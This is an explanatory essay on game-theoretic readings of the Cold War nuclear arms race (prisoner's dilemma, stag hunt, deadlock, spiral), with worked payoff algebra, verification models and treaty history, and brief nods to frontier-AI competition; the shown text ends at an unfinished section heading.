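# Was the nuclear arms race a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a spiral? The Cold War arms control record and its bearing on AI

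## What does it mean to call an arms race a game?

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union to build more and better nuclear weapons. It ran from the late 1940s to the end of the Cold War, and each country held around thirty thousand warheads or more at its peak. Over the same decades the two governments negotiated agreements on testing, missiles and missile defences. Some of these held for a long time, while one was never ratified by either side.

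Scholars disagree about why the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons when both often said they wanted fewer. In *Arms Races and Arms Control*, Kydd names three major theories of arms races from post-war American social science: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the spiral model and the deterrence model. Other scholars prefer a game called the stag hunt. A simpler possibility is that one or both sides did not want to stop. Plous (1993) observed in *The Nuclear Arms Race* that the prisoner's dilemma had been the usual choice for the US–Soviet case. People who write about the competition to build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, now use the same labels, often with the nuclear race as their precedent. The arguments depend on the labels' exact meanings.

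### Players, choices and payoffs

Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, define a game as any situation in which two or more actors, called players, make choices that affect one another, so that none of them decides the outcome alone. The definition does not imply that the stakes are small.

The earliest applications of game theory to international conflict, in the 1950s, mostly assumed zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Arms control would be pointless in such a game, because no agreement could leave both sides better off. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, did much to establish the view that enemies can have common interests as well as conflicting ones. All the arguments about missed chances for restraint depend on this view.

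The simplest model of an arms race has two players, each a whole government treated as though it had one mind. Each has two choices. It can restrain itself, which might mean keeping a treaty or leaving a new missile unbuilt, or it can arm. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. That gives four possible outcomes, with state A's payoff written first in each cell:

| | B restrains | B arms |
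|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **A arms** | T, S | P, P |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the conventional letters for the four payoffs. T is the "temptation" payoff for arming alone, R the "reward" for mutual restraint, P the "punishment" for mutual arming, and S the "sucker" payoff for restraint while the other side arms.

A payoff covers everything a government cares about, including safety, money, prestige and the demands of its arms industry. In the simplest version, the numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the government's best to 1 for its worst, so a 4 does not mean twice as good as a 2.

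A choice is dominant if it is the better one whatever the other player does. An outcome is an equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome.

### Three rankings of the same four outcomes

| Game | T (arm alone) | R (both restrain) | P (both arm) | S (restrain alone) | Equilibrium |
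|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both arm |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both restrain, or both arm |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both arm |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraint if its rival restrains itself. If the rival arms, the state gets 2 by arming and 1 by restraint. Arming is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant strategy. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from 3 to 4 by arming.

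The prisoner's dilemma is a product of the Cold War. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on military strategy, and in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

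This ranking means that rival states arm out of greed as well as fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should arm. A government would arm even if it were certain of its rival's good faith, so the two governments would need more than a better understanding of each other. The payoff from cheating has to change, for example through the prospect of many more rounds and a good chance of being caught.

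The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a hare, the others get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to arms. In his version, the best outcome for every state is that all cooperate and disarm. The second best is to keep a high level of arms while others disarm, the third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and the worst is to be disarmed while others are armed.

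If its rival shows restraint, a state now gets 4 from restraint and 3 from arming. If its rival arms, it gets 2 from arming and 1 from restraint. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual arming. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each would keep an agreement to show restraint if it expected the other to keep it.

Jervis lists several reasons a state might doubt that a rival will do what is best for itself. The rival may misunderstand the situation, lack control over its impulses, or worry that someone else is unreliable. Voicing such a suspicion makes matters worse, since it gives the others grounds to expect a defection and so to defect first. The sizes of the payoffs, not just their ranking, determine how sure a state must be that its rival will cooperate before restraint becomes its best choice.

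(Definitions of the stag hunt vary a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that R come first and S last, which leaves room for P above T. Jervis's order suits weapons better, since an armed state would normally rather face a disarmed rival than an armed one.)

In deadlock, a state prefers an arms race to an arms control agreement. Oye uses the superpowers as the example in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, writing that if both prefer arms racing to arms control, conflict is inevitable. Arming is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but each state gets a payoff of 3 from mutual arming and only 2 from mutual restraint, so neither loses anything by failing to agree.

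One state with deadlock preferences is enough to rule out a bargain. If it faces a state with stag-hunt preferences, it will arm whatever the other does. Once the second state understands this, it arms too, even though it would have welcomed a treaty, because it prefers both states arming (2) to being the only one that doesn't (1).

All three games can therefore end with both sides arming, so a count of missiles will not show which one was being played. T, P and S are in the same order in every row of the table, but R, the payoff for mutual restraint, comes second in the prisoner's dilemma, first in the stag hunt and third in deadlock. The dispute is entirely about how much each government wanted mutual restraint, and the race itself gives less evidence about that payoff than about any other.

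A British memorandum that Jervis reprints shows how easily planners can overlook mutual restraint. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote to the Committee of Imperial Defence about rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. Nicholson recommended building. As Jervis notes, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. He ranked T, P and S but left out R, so his reasoning fits all three games equally well.

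Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer of a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a shared interest. This seems the right order of inquiry, but it does not settle the US–Soviet case, where the two sides did sign agreements and documents from both capitals bear on what their leaders wanted.

Another possible ranking is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. Theorists have often used it to model nuclear crises, in which each side wants the other to give way and neither wants war. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) sets it aside for arms races because the game is highly unstable, whereas in an arms race both sides defect year after year.

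### Why the spiral is not a fourth table

A two-by-two table describes players with fixed preferences who each choose once. Zagare and Slantchev consider this its main limitation, because the table poorly represents situations in which moves and countermoves decide the result. The spiral model describes such a situation.

The spiral rests on what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to try to make itself safer make others less safe. A navy that keeps a country's shipping lanes open can also blockade its neighbours. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes this dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral, since states that seek only security can still drive each other into competition. The strength of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

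An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose both superpowers have stag-hunt preferences, but neither is sure of the other. Moscow puts the chance that Washington has aggressive aims at 30 per cent. It expects an aggressive Washington to build a certain new missile without fail, and a merely nervous Washington to build it half the time. Washington builds it. The standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, Bayes' rule, now gives

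0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

Moscow now puts the chance that Washington is aggressive at 46 per cent, up from 30, even though Washington built the missile out of fear. If that increase leads Moscow to build one too, Washington will revise its estimate of Moscow in the same way, and each round will begin with more fear than the last.

Nobody in this example reasons badly. Earlier writers had often blamed spirals on psychological bias, but Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, built a formal model in which a build-up raises the other side's fear even though both sides are rational. Each state in the model is unsure of the other's aims and of what the other believes about its own. Kydd needs the second kind of uncertainty because a frightened state and a greedy one may both build, and the rival has to guess which it faces. Under some conditions, a state that wants only security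 can escape the spiral by not building, which shows that it is not greedy.

Both states rank mutual restraint first throughout the example. Only their beliefs change, not their payoffs, so the spiral adds no ranking of its own to the other three. Glaser raises a complication in a note. A state that wants only security may come to see expansion as useful once it faces a greedy rival, which changes its preferences from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. Some of Glaser's game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not vary with the opponent, and Glaser accepted that a better treatment would need a game with several periods.

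The deterrence model is the opposite of the spiral model. It assumes the opponent really is aggressive and will take a concession as a reason to ask for more.

The choice among these readings matters because each recommends a different policy. A prisoner's dilemma calls for inspection and penalties, a stag hunt for assurance, a spiral for a convincing concession, and deadlock for no treaty until somebody's preferences change. A concession that would calm a frightened rival rewards an aggressive one, which a build-up would deter, but the same build-up would make a frightened rival more afraid.

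### The weapons and the agreements

For the superpowers, arming mainly meant building missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in flight, then coasts and falls to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The SALT II treaty, as reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, bases that figure on the shortest distance between the continental territories of the two countries. Most ICBMs stood in underground silos. The rest of the long-range forces were heavy bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

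A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they are used. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. In a crisis, a state can wait if it is confident of its second strike, but it has a reason to fire early if it fears losing its weapons on the ground.

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each with its own target. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) dates the first American deployment to 1970 and notes that some MIRVed missiles can hit targets 1,500 kilometres apart. It also explains that land-based MIRVed missiles are tempting targets because one hit destroys several warheads. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, attacking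 all 100 silos would take 200 missiles, more than the attacker has. With ten warheads per missile, it would take 20 missiles, and the victim would lose 1,000 warheads.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. A rival could see it as preparation for a first strike, because even a system too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles the rival had left after such a strike.

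Each side watched the other mainly by satellite. The treaties call this "national technical means", a phrase that, according to the glossary in NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, also covers aircraft and electronic and seismic monitoring. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile, so the SALT II negotiators agreed to count any launcher of a type developed and tested for MIRVed missiles as a MIRV launcher.

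The main agreements were these:

- **Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963.** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records. Tests underground remained legal.
- **ABM Treaty, 26 May 1972.** One of the two products of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It prohibited a defence of the national territory and, by the account in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, held each side to 200 interceptors, later 100.
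- **SALT I Interim Agreement, 26 May 1972.** The other product of the same talks, with a term of five years. It stopped the construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers and, according to NTI, capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.
- **SALT II, 18 June 1979.** It set a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers for each side, due to fall to 2,250 in 1981, with lower limits for MIRVed missiles. Neither side ratified it, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
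- **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 8 December 1987.** The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

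## Was the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The nuclear race was a prisoner's dilemma if each superpower preferred a lead over its rival to mutual restraint (T > R), mutual restraint to a mutual race (R > P), and a mutual race to falling behind (P > S). On this view, restraint was better than a mutual race because racing cost a great deal of money and left neither side safer.

The danger of falling behind is the easiest of these to document. In 1949 and 1950 American officials and scientists argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. As Jervis recounts, opponents thought the American margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Advocates, who won the argument, replied that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their reply shows that they ranked S very low, but not that they ranked T above R, since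 a state with stag-hunt preferences also arms when it expects its rival to.

The value of a lone lead is much harder to establish. A side with more missiles might hope to win a crisis, or even to disarm its rival in a first strike. But Jervis notes that a government may be unable to turn a lead in weapons into political advantage. If the rival would still have enough missiles after an attack to destroy the leading side's cities, a thousand extra warheads give that side very little. T, the payoff from arming alone, may then fall below R, the payoff from mutual restraint, which makes the game a stag hunt.

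Jervis thinks the price of the weapons is a smaller harm of racing than the lost gains from cooperation and the greater danger of needless races and wars. These harms make mutual arming less attractive, but pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it more attractive, because it leads a government to value arms for their own sake. Under enough of this pressure, the government would prefer mutual arming (P) to mutual restraint (R), and the result would be deadlock.

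The earliest formal models of arms races did not include choices. In the equations Lewis Richardson wrote in 1919, each country's arms building followed automatically from the threat it saw and its public's resistance to paying. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) describes how scholars after the Second World War came to use the prisoner's dilemma instead, with repeated play representing the possibility of arms control. The earliest work it cites for this is Glenn Snyder's, from 1971, about two decades after the game was invented at RAND. According to *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998), Kenneth Waltz treated arms levels as a prisoner's dilemma in 1979, and Arthur Stein did the same for the SALT agreements in 1982. The model therefore seems to have become standard in the 1970s and early 1980s, when scholars had agreements to explain as well as a race.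 A prisoner's dilemma played once can explain only the race. Plous, whose surveys of politicians point to a different game, was thus objecting to an established view.

### How repetition permits restraint

The superpowers made new weapons decisions every year, and each could respond to what the other had done. Oye thinks military budgets fit a repeated game fairly well, because next year's options look much like this year's. A surprise attack is closer to a game played once, since it changes the options that follow.

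The best-known study of the repeated game is a computer tournament that Axelrod ran among programs submitted by game theorists and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each program played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the others, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second, larger tournament whose entrants all knew the first result. Tit for tat never outscores the player it is facing, but it does well overall because it gets so many others to cooperate.

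How much must a government care about the future for restraint to pay? To answer this, the payoffs have to measure how much it values each outcome, and not only the order. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. An impatient government has a low d, and so does one that doubts the relationship will last. Suppose each side restrains itself until the other arms, and from then on arms for good. A side that keeps to restraint gets

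R + dR + d²R + … = R ÷ (1 − d).

A side that cheats gets T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP ÷ (1 − d).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which rearranges to

**d ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).**

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, d must be at least (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5 for the agreement to hold. A government with a d of 0.8 values lasting restraint at 15 and cheating at 12, so it keeps the agreement. A government with a d of 0.3 values them at about 4.3 and 4.9, so it cheats. Axelrod's tournament payoffs also give a threshold of 0.5.

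The result depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. If both sides knew, each would arm in that round because it would have nothing further to lose. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye replies that governments seldom know when their dealings will end, though a leader in a final term may care less about the future than one who hopes for re-election.

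Axelrod concluded that arms control could develop tacitly, without treaties, once the two superpowers knew they would be dealing with each other indefinitely. The durability of the relationship mattered more than trust. In one of his examples, soldiers in the trenches in 1915 left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs. Spy satellites may be a Cold War parallel. Fearon suggests that an unspoken threat to retaliate in kind could protect satellites on both sides.

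If the condition is met, restraint is possible but not certain. In an example where d is again 0.8, each government chooses one of two policies for the whole relationship: always arm, or restrain until the other arms.

| Policies | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Both restrain conditionally | 15, 15 |
| One always arms, the other restrains conditionally | 12 to the first, 9 to the second |
| Both always arm | 10, 10 |

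The order is now 15, 12, 10, 9, as in a stag hunt. Two governments that would each cheat in a single round may still both prefer lasting restraint, but fail to get it because neither expects it of the other. Jervis likewise treats the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in terms similar to the stag hunt. The two readings are therefore closer than their one-round tables suggest, at least for governments that care enough about the future.

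### Inspection, delay and breakout

The condition above assumes that the victim responds in the very next round. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for k rounds. The cheater then collects T for k rounds before its payoff drops to P, and the same algebra gives

**dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).**

With the payoffs used so far, the lowest d that sustains restraint rises quickly:

| Rounds of unanswered cheating (k) | Lowest d |
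|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Fearon reaches an equivalent condition in continuous time. If states could detect and answer a violation instantly, cheating would gain them nothing and there would be no enforcement problem. Axelrod argues that the only stable arms control agreements are those whose violations the other side can detect soon enough. He notes that each superpower sometimes probed the limits of its agreements, and he advises a prompt but moderate response, because if small violations accumulate, the eventual response may have to be dangerously large.

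On this account, inspection shortens the time in which a government can gain by cheating, but leaves it just as greedy. A government with a d of 0.6 would break an agreement that allowed it three rounds of unanswered cheating, but keep one that allowed it only one. The time the victim needs to respond matters as well as the time it needs to notice. If it spots a violation at once but takes five years to build its answer, it has still lost five years. But the cheater also needs years to build, so early discovery may leave it with an unfinished missile and no lead.

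Sudden breakout is a harder problem. The formula gives both sides the payoff P after the cheating ends, but weapons accumulate, so a state that has built in secret enters the next phase of the race ahead. If that head start raises its payoff after discovery from 2 to 2.8, d must be at least 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, even if the victim responds after one round. If the head start raises the payoff to 3 or more, no value of d below 1 is enough. A state that could win outright by attacking would not have to face a next round.

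Fearon's 2011 paper objects to the standard repeated game on these grounds, since its players can neither accumulate weapons nor use them. In Fearon's model, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender. Two equal states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1 ÷ (m − 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's force, they stop at one unit each. If it needs only 1.1 times, they stop at eleven.

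In this model, a unit is whatever a state can build before its rival can react, so poor monitoring leads to larger forces. Breakout is more dangerous at low levels of arms, where one hidden unit may decide a war, than at high levels, where it hardly matters, so deep disarmament needs better inspection than a generous ceiling does. Up to the stopping point, mutual arming makes both states safer, contrary to what the prisoner's dilemma assumes. The model suits armies better than nuclear forces, because a country with a handful of surviving warheads can do terrible harm without winning anything. Still, it gives a reason for some arming, and it makes the growth to tens of thousands of warheads seem even stranger.

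Another approach treats detection as uncertain instead of slow. *The Geometry of the Arms Race* (Brams, Davis and Straffin, 1979) models the superpowers as players in a prisoner's dilemma who can each detect the other's choice with some probability. Each may adopt conditional cooperation, showing restraint if it detects restraint and arming if it detects arming.

Suppose Washington follows that policy and reads Moscow's choice correctly with probability p. If Moscow restrains itself, it gets R when Washington reads it correctly and S when Washington makes a mistake. If Moscow arms, it gets P when Washington is right and T when Washington is wrong. Restraint is the better choice for Moscow if

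**p ≥ (T − S) ÷ [(T − S) + (R − P)].**

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Moscow has a reason for restraint only if Washington judges correctly at least 75 per cent of the time whether Moscow is cheating. A government that wants an agreement therefore benefits from being easy to monitor. False alarms matter as much as missed violations, because a state that expects to be punished even when it complies may as well cheat.

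Washington's promise is the weak point because, once Washington has detected Soviet restraint, it would still do better in that round by arming. Moscow therefore needs some reason to believe that Washington won't arm, and repetition can supply one. Wittman took up the same problem in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asking what keeps an agreement in force when verification is imperfect and no third party can enforce it.

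People who can inspect each other's weapons do not always use inspection to reassure each other. Pilisuk (1984) ran a laboratory version of the arms-race dilemma in which players could ask to inspect the other's armaments, refuse such a request, or end the game with a surprise attack. Pilisuk found deception where inspection was available and, in the abstract's words, "an unhappy tendency" towards pre-emptive attack. The experiment shows that an offer of inspection can be a bluff, but a laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about governments.

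### Changing the payoffs

If the payoffs determine whether restraint can last, governments may try to change them. Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to work out which changes make cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual restraint (a higher R), less harm from being exploited (a higher S), smaller gains from exploiting the other side (a lower T), and greater harm from mutual arming (a lower P). Cooperation also becomes more likely if each side has more reason to expect it from the other.

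These changes affect the repeated-game condition by different amounts. If T, R, P and S start at 4, 3, 2 and 1, raising R by half a point cuts the lowest workable d from 0.5 to 0.25. Lowering T by half a point instead cuts it to 0.33, and lowering P by the same amount cuts it to 0.4. Changing S makes no difference, because a government that is sure its rival will start with restraint never expects to receive S.

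Real governments are not so sure, and Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If he is right, a country can gain from making its rival less vulnerable. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A Soviet government that could survive American cheating would have less reason to arm or to fire early. The United States would lose some of its power to threaten but face a calmer opponent. Oye adds that a superpower can lower its own T by buying defensive weapons rather than offensive ones, which also reduces its rival's fear. During SALT I, American negotiators also tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, in which each side's safety rests on the other's ability to retaliate.

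Jervis argues that breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones also helps. Each side can see at every step whether the other has kept its word, and it would gain little from a single betrayal compared with continued cooperation.

Each of these measures has risks. Making mutual arming too damaging turns the game into chicken, which gives each side a reason to threaten disaster. A government that stresses how much it gains from an agreement invites its rival to demand more in return. Protecting the rival's missiles gives the rival more freedom to cause trouble elsewhere. Jervis thinks a state is in the best position when it could withstand some cheating but would suffer badly in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Mutual deterrence comes close to this, provided neither side can protect itself from retaliation.

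### Wagner's objection

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that scholars who explained international cooperation with a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma had usually picked a model that did not fit the problem well enough. Downs and colleagues report and dispute one of Wagner's reasons, which is that a model should let each player act on knowledge of the other's play. In a two-by-two table, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice.

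This argument has considerable merit. States build missiles over years, often in view of their rival's satellites, and can change their plans. Jervis had already noted that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before choosing. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb programme in effect argued that the United States could safely move second.

In a stag hunt, seeing the other side's choice is enough to secure mutual restraint. If Washington restrains itself first and Moscow observes this, Moscow compares 4 for restraint with 3 for arming and restrains itself too. In a prisoner's dilemma, Moscow would see Washington's restraint and take the 4 for arming alone. But if Washington can then revise its choice, it will arm as well, and both will end up with 2. Quick revision therefore removes much of the dilemma, because Moscow cannot keep its 4 and must choose between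 3 for lasting restraint and 2 for a race.

Downs and colleagues thought Wagner was defining the problem away. They wrote that if a state can respond to its rival's move within a week, one should model the situation as "a-game-a-week". Even so, both positions imply that restraint can hold if the response is fast. A government that values a payoff next year at 0.8 of the same payoff today values one next week at about 0.996, so weekly rounds easily satisfy the repeated-game condition.

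For nuclear weapons the response was often slow. With an annual d of 0.8 and the usual payoffs, restraint survives only if the victim responds within about three years of the start of the cheater's advantage. A new missile or submarine could take longer than that to design and deploy. Oye names two further obstacles. Washington and Moscow disagreed about what counted as a breach of détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s, and arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one. Wagner's objection is therefore convincing against the one-shot table but much less so against a repeated game with long delays.

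The repeated game is also incomplete, because it has only one option for restraint. The superpowers could have written many different agreements, and each side would have preferred some to others. Fearon's 1998 article instead models two stages, in which states first bargain over which agreement to have and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. A government that cares a lot about the future will find an agreement easier to keep, but it will also hold out longer for good terms because it expects to live with them for a long time.

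In the model's simplest version, two deals are on offer and each side waits for the other to concede. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year in total, each deal gives a different side 60 per cent of that, and each side loses 0.5 a year until they agree. If they do not settle at once, the expected wait is about 1.1 years when they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and about 5.6 years when they are more patient and discount it at 2 per cent. Patience would let the superpowers keep a treaty, but it could also have delayed their signing one. Fearon suggests that this accounts for the early Cold War arms competition better than the repeated prisoner's dilemma does alone.

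Fearon's model also implies that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. The agreements they did reach will therefore mostly cover weapons for which cheating was easy to detect or would have gained little, so a good record of compliance would not show that the temptation to arm alone was weak in the rest of the arms race.

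## Was it a stag hunt?

A hunter in Rousseau's story may leave his post because he doubts that the others will stay at theirs, rather than out of greed. On the stag-hunt reading, once each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, both preferred mutual restraint to a lone lead (R > T) and kept arming only because each doubted that the other would hold back. Some writers on AI prefer the game's other name, the trust dilemma.

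A nuclear lead gave a country little advantage over a rival with a secure second strike, and it could put that country in danger by frightening the rival into firing early. If both governments believed this, neither had much to gain by cheating, and inspections served mainly to reassure them.

### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability, in Washington's judgement, that Moscow will restrain itself. If Washington shows restraint, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise. If it arms, it gets T with probability p and P otherwise. Restraint is at least as good as arming if

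pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P.

Collecting terms gives p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), and therefore

**p ≥ (P − S) ÷ [(R − T) + (P − S)].**

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will show restraint at which a state's best choice is to do the same. R − T is what a state loses by arming against a restrained rival, and P − S is what it loses by showing restraint against an armed one. The threshold depends on the relative size of these two losses.

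| Case | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Restraint alone is a disaster | 4 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 0.875 |
| A lone lead is almost as good as mutual restraint | 4 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| A lone lead is no better than a race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Falling behind hardly matters | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome in every row. But when S is −5, a government will still arm even if it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival will show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma there is no threshold, because T is higher than R and arming is the better choice at every value of p.

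The last row is a problem for the stag-hunt reading. If a secure second strike made a lead worthless, it should also have made falling behind nearly harmless. Two governments fully confident that they could retaliate would have needed very little trust in each other, and it is hard to see why they would have built tens of thousands of warheads. The stag-hunt reading works only if leaders saw little use in a lead of their own but great danger in their rival's.

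Leaders could have thought this way if they doubted that their second-strike capability would last. The technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but officials in Washington and Moscow never concluded that mutual vulnerability was permanent, and both governments kept looking for new weapons or strategies that would let them escape it. This supports the stag-hunt reading only up to a point, because a government that hopes to escape vulnerability also has a use for a lead, which may push T back above R.

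### How two willing states can both arm

The probability p is lower than the chance that the rival wants mutual restraint, because a rival that wants it will still arm if it is afraid. Suppose Washington is 90 per cent sure that Moscow prefers mutual restraint but thinks that, if so, there is only a 50 per cent chance that Moscow trusts Washington enough to hold back. Then p is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so Washington arms. If Moscow reasons in the same way, it arms too, even though both governments want mutual restraint and each believes the other probably does.

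A small chance that a rival is really greedy can have a large effect. Suppose each government knows its own payoffs but not its rival's, and believes the rival is one of four types. Three of the types want mutual restraint. They value it (R) at 4, arming while the other side holds back (T) at 3, and mutual arming (P) at 2, but differ in how much they would suffer if they alone showed restraint.

| Type of government | Chance | S | Trust threshold | Most restraint it can expect |
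|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10% | any | none, always arms | – |
| Terrified | 20% | −17 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Worried | 30% | −1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Calm | 40% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

One government in ten is greedy and arms whatever happens, so no government can put the chance that its rival will show restraint above 0.90. That is too low for a terrified government, which therefore arms as well. The chance of restraint is then at most 0.70, which is too low for a worried government. Once worried governments arm, it is at most 0.40, which is too low even for a calm one. Every government therefore arms, although nine in ten would have preferred mutual restraint. If the chance of greed were 4 per cent instead of 10, the argument would fail at its first step, because a 0.96 chance of restraint is enough for a terrified government, and all three types that want restraint could show it.

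Even then, mutual arming would remain an equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Mutual arming is risk-dominant whenever the trust threshold is above 0.5. With S at −5, a government with no idea what its rival would do should arm.

An arms treaty requires trust for years, much longer than Rousseau's stag hunt. Jervis points out that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to feel the same. Suppose Washington is 95 per cent sure that the present Soviet leadership will show restraint, but sees a 20 per cent chance that a more ambitious one will replace it during the life of a treaty. Its confidence in lasting restraint is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is high enough to justify cooperating if S is 1 but not if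 S is −5. Kydd later built a model of the Cold War around thresholds like these.

### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

This algebra shows that two states with stag-hunt preferences could have ended up in the nuclear race. Whether the superpowers had such preferences is a question of fact, which the psychologist S. Plous tried to answer in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985). The article used survey data from the United States Senate and from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, along with public statements by politicians in both countries. It concluded that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model because the two sides did not share one table of payoffs, and each side's own picture of the table was wrong.

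Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. In the definition Plous gave in 1993, both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms, and believe that the other side would most like to arm alone. The first two conditions put R first and S last, as in a stag hunt. The third makes each side think that it faces a player from a prisoner's dilemma. If we fill in the middle of the rankings in the usual order, the situation looks like this:

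| | Washington's ranking | Moscow's ranking | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Washington sees it | R > T > P > S | T > R > P > S | Both arm |
| As Moscow sees it | T > R > P > S | R > T > P > S | Both arm |
| In fact | R > T > P > S | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both arm |

Each side expects the other to arm whatever happens. In terms of the trust threshold, each puts p close to zero, so even a slight fear of being left behind is enough to make it arm. The perceptual dilemma is therefore a special case of the stag hunt, in which each side doubts the other because it is mistaken about what the other wants.

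Experience may not correct the mistake, because each government predicted that its rival would arm and then sees it do so. *War and Misperception*, an article on how leaders misjudge other states, observes that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than the situation it faces. An American official surprised by a new Soviet missile would therefore tend to think that Moscow was more ambitious than it had seemed, and would be slower to consider that Moscow might fear an American one.

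### Would an unconditional first step help?

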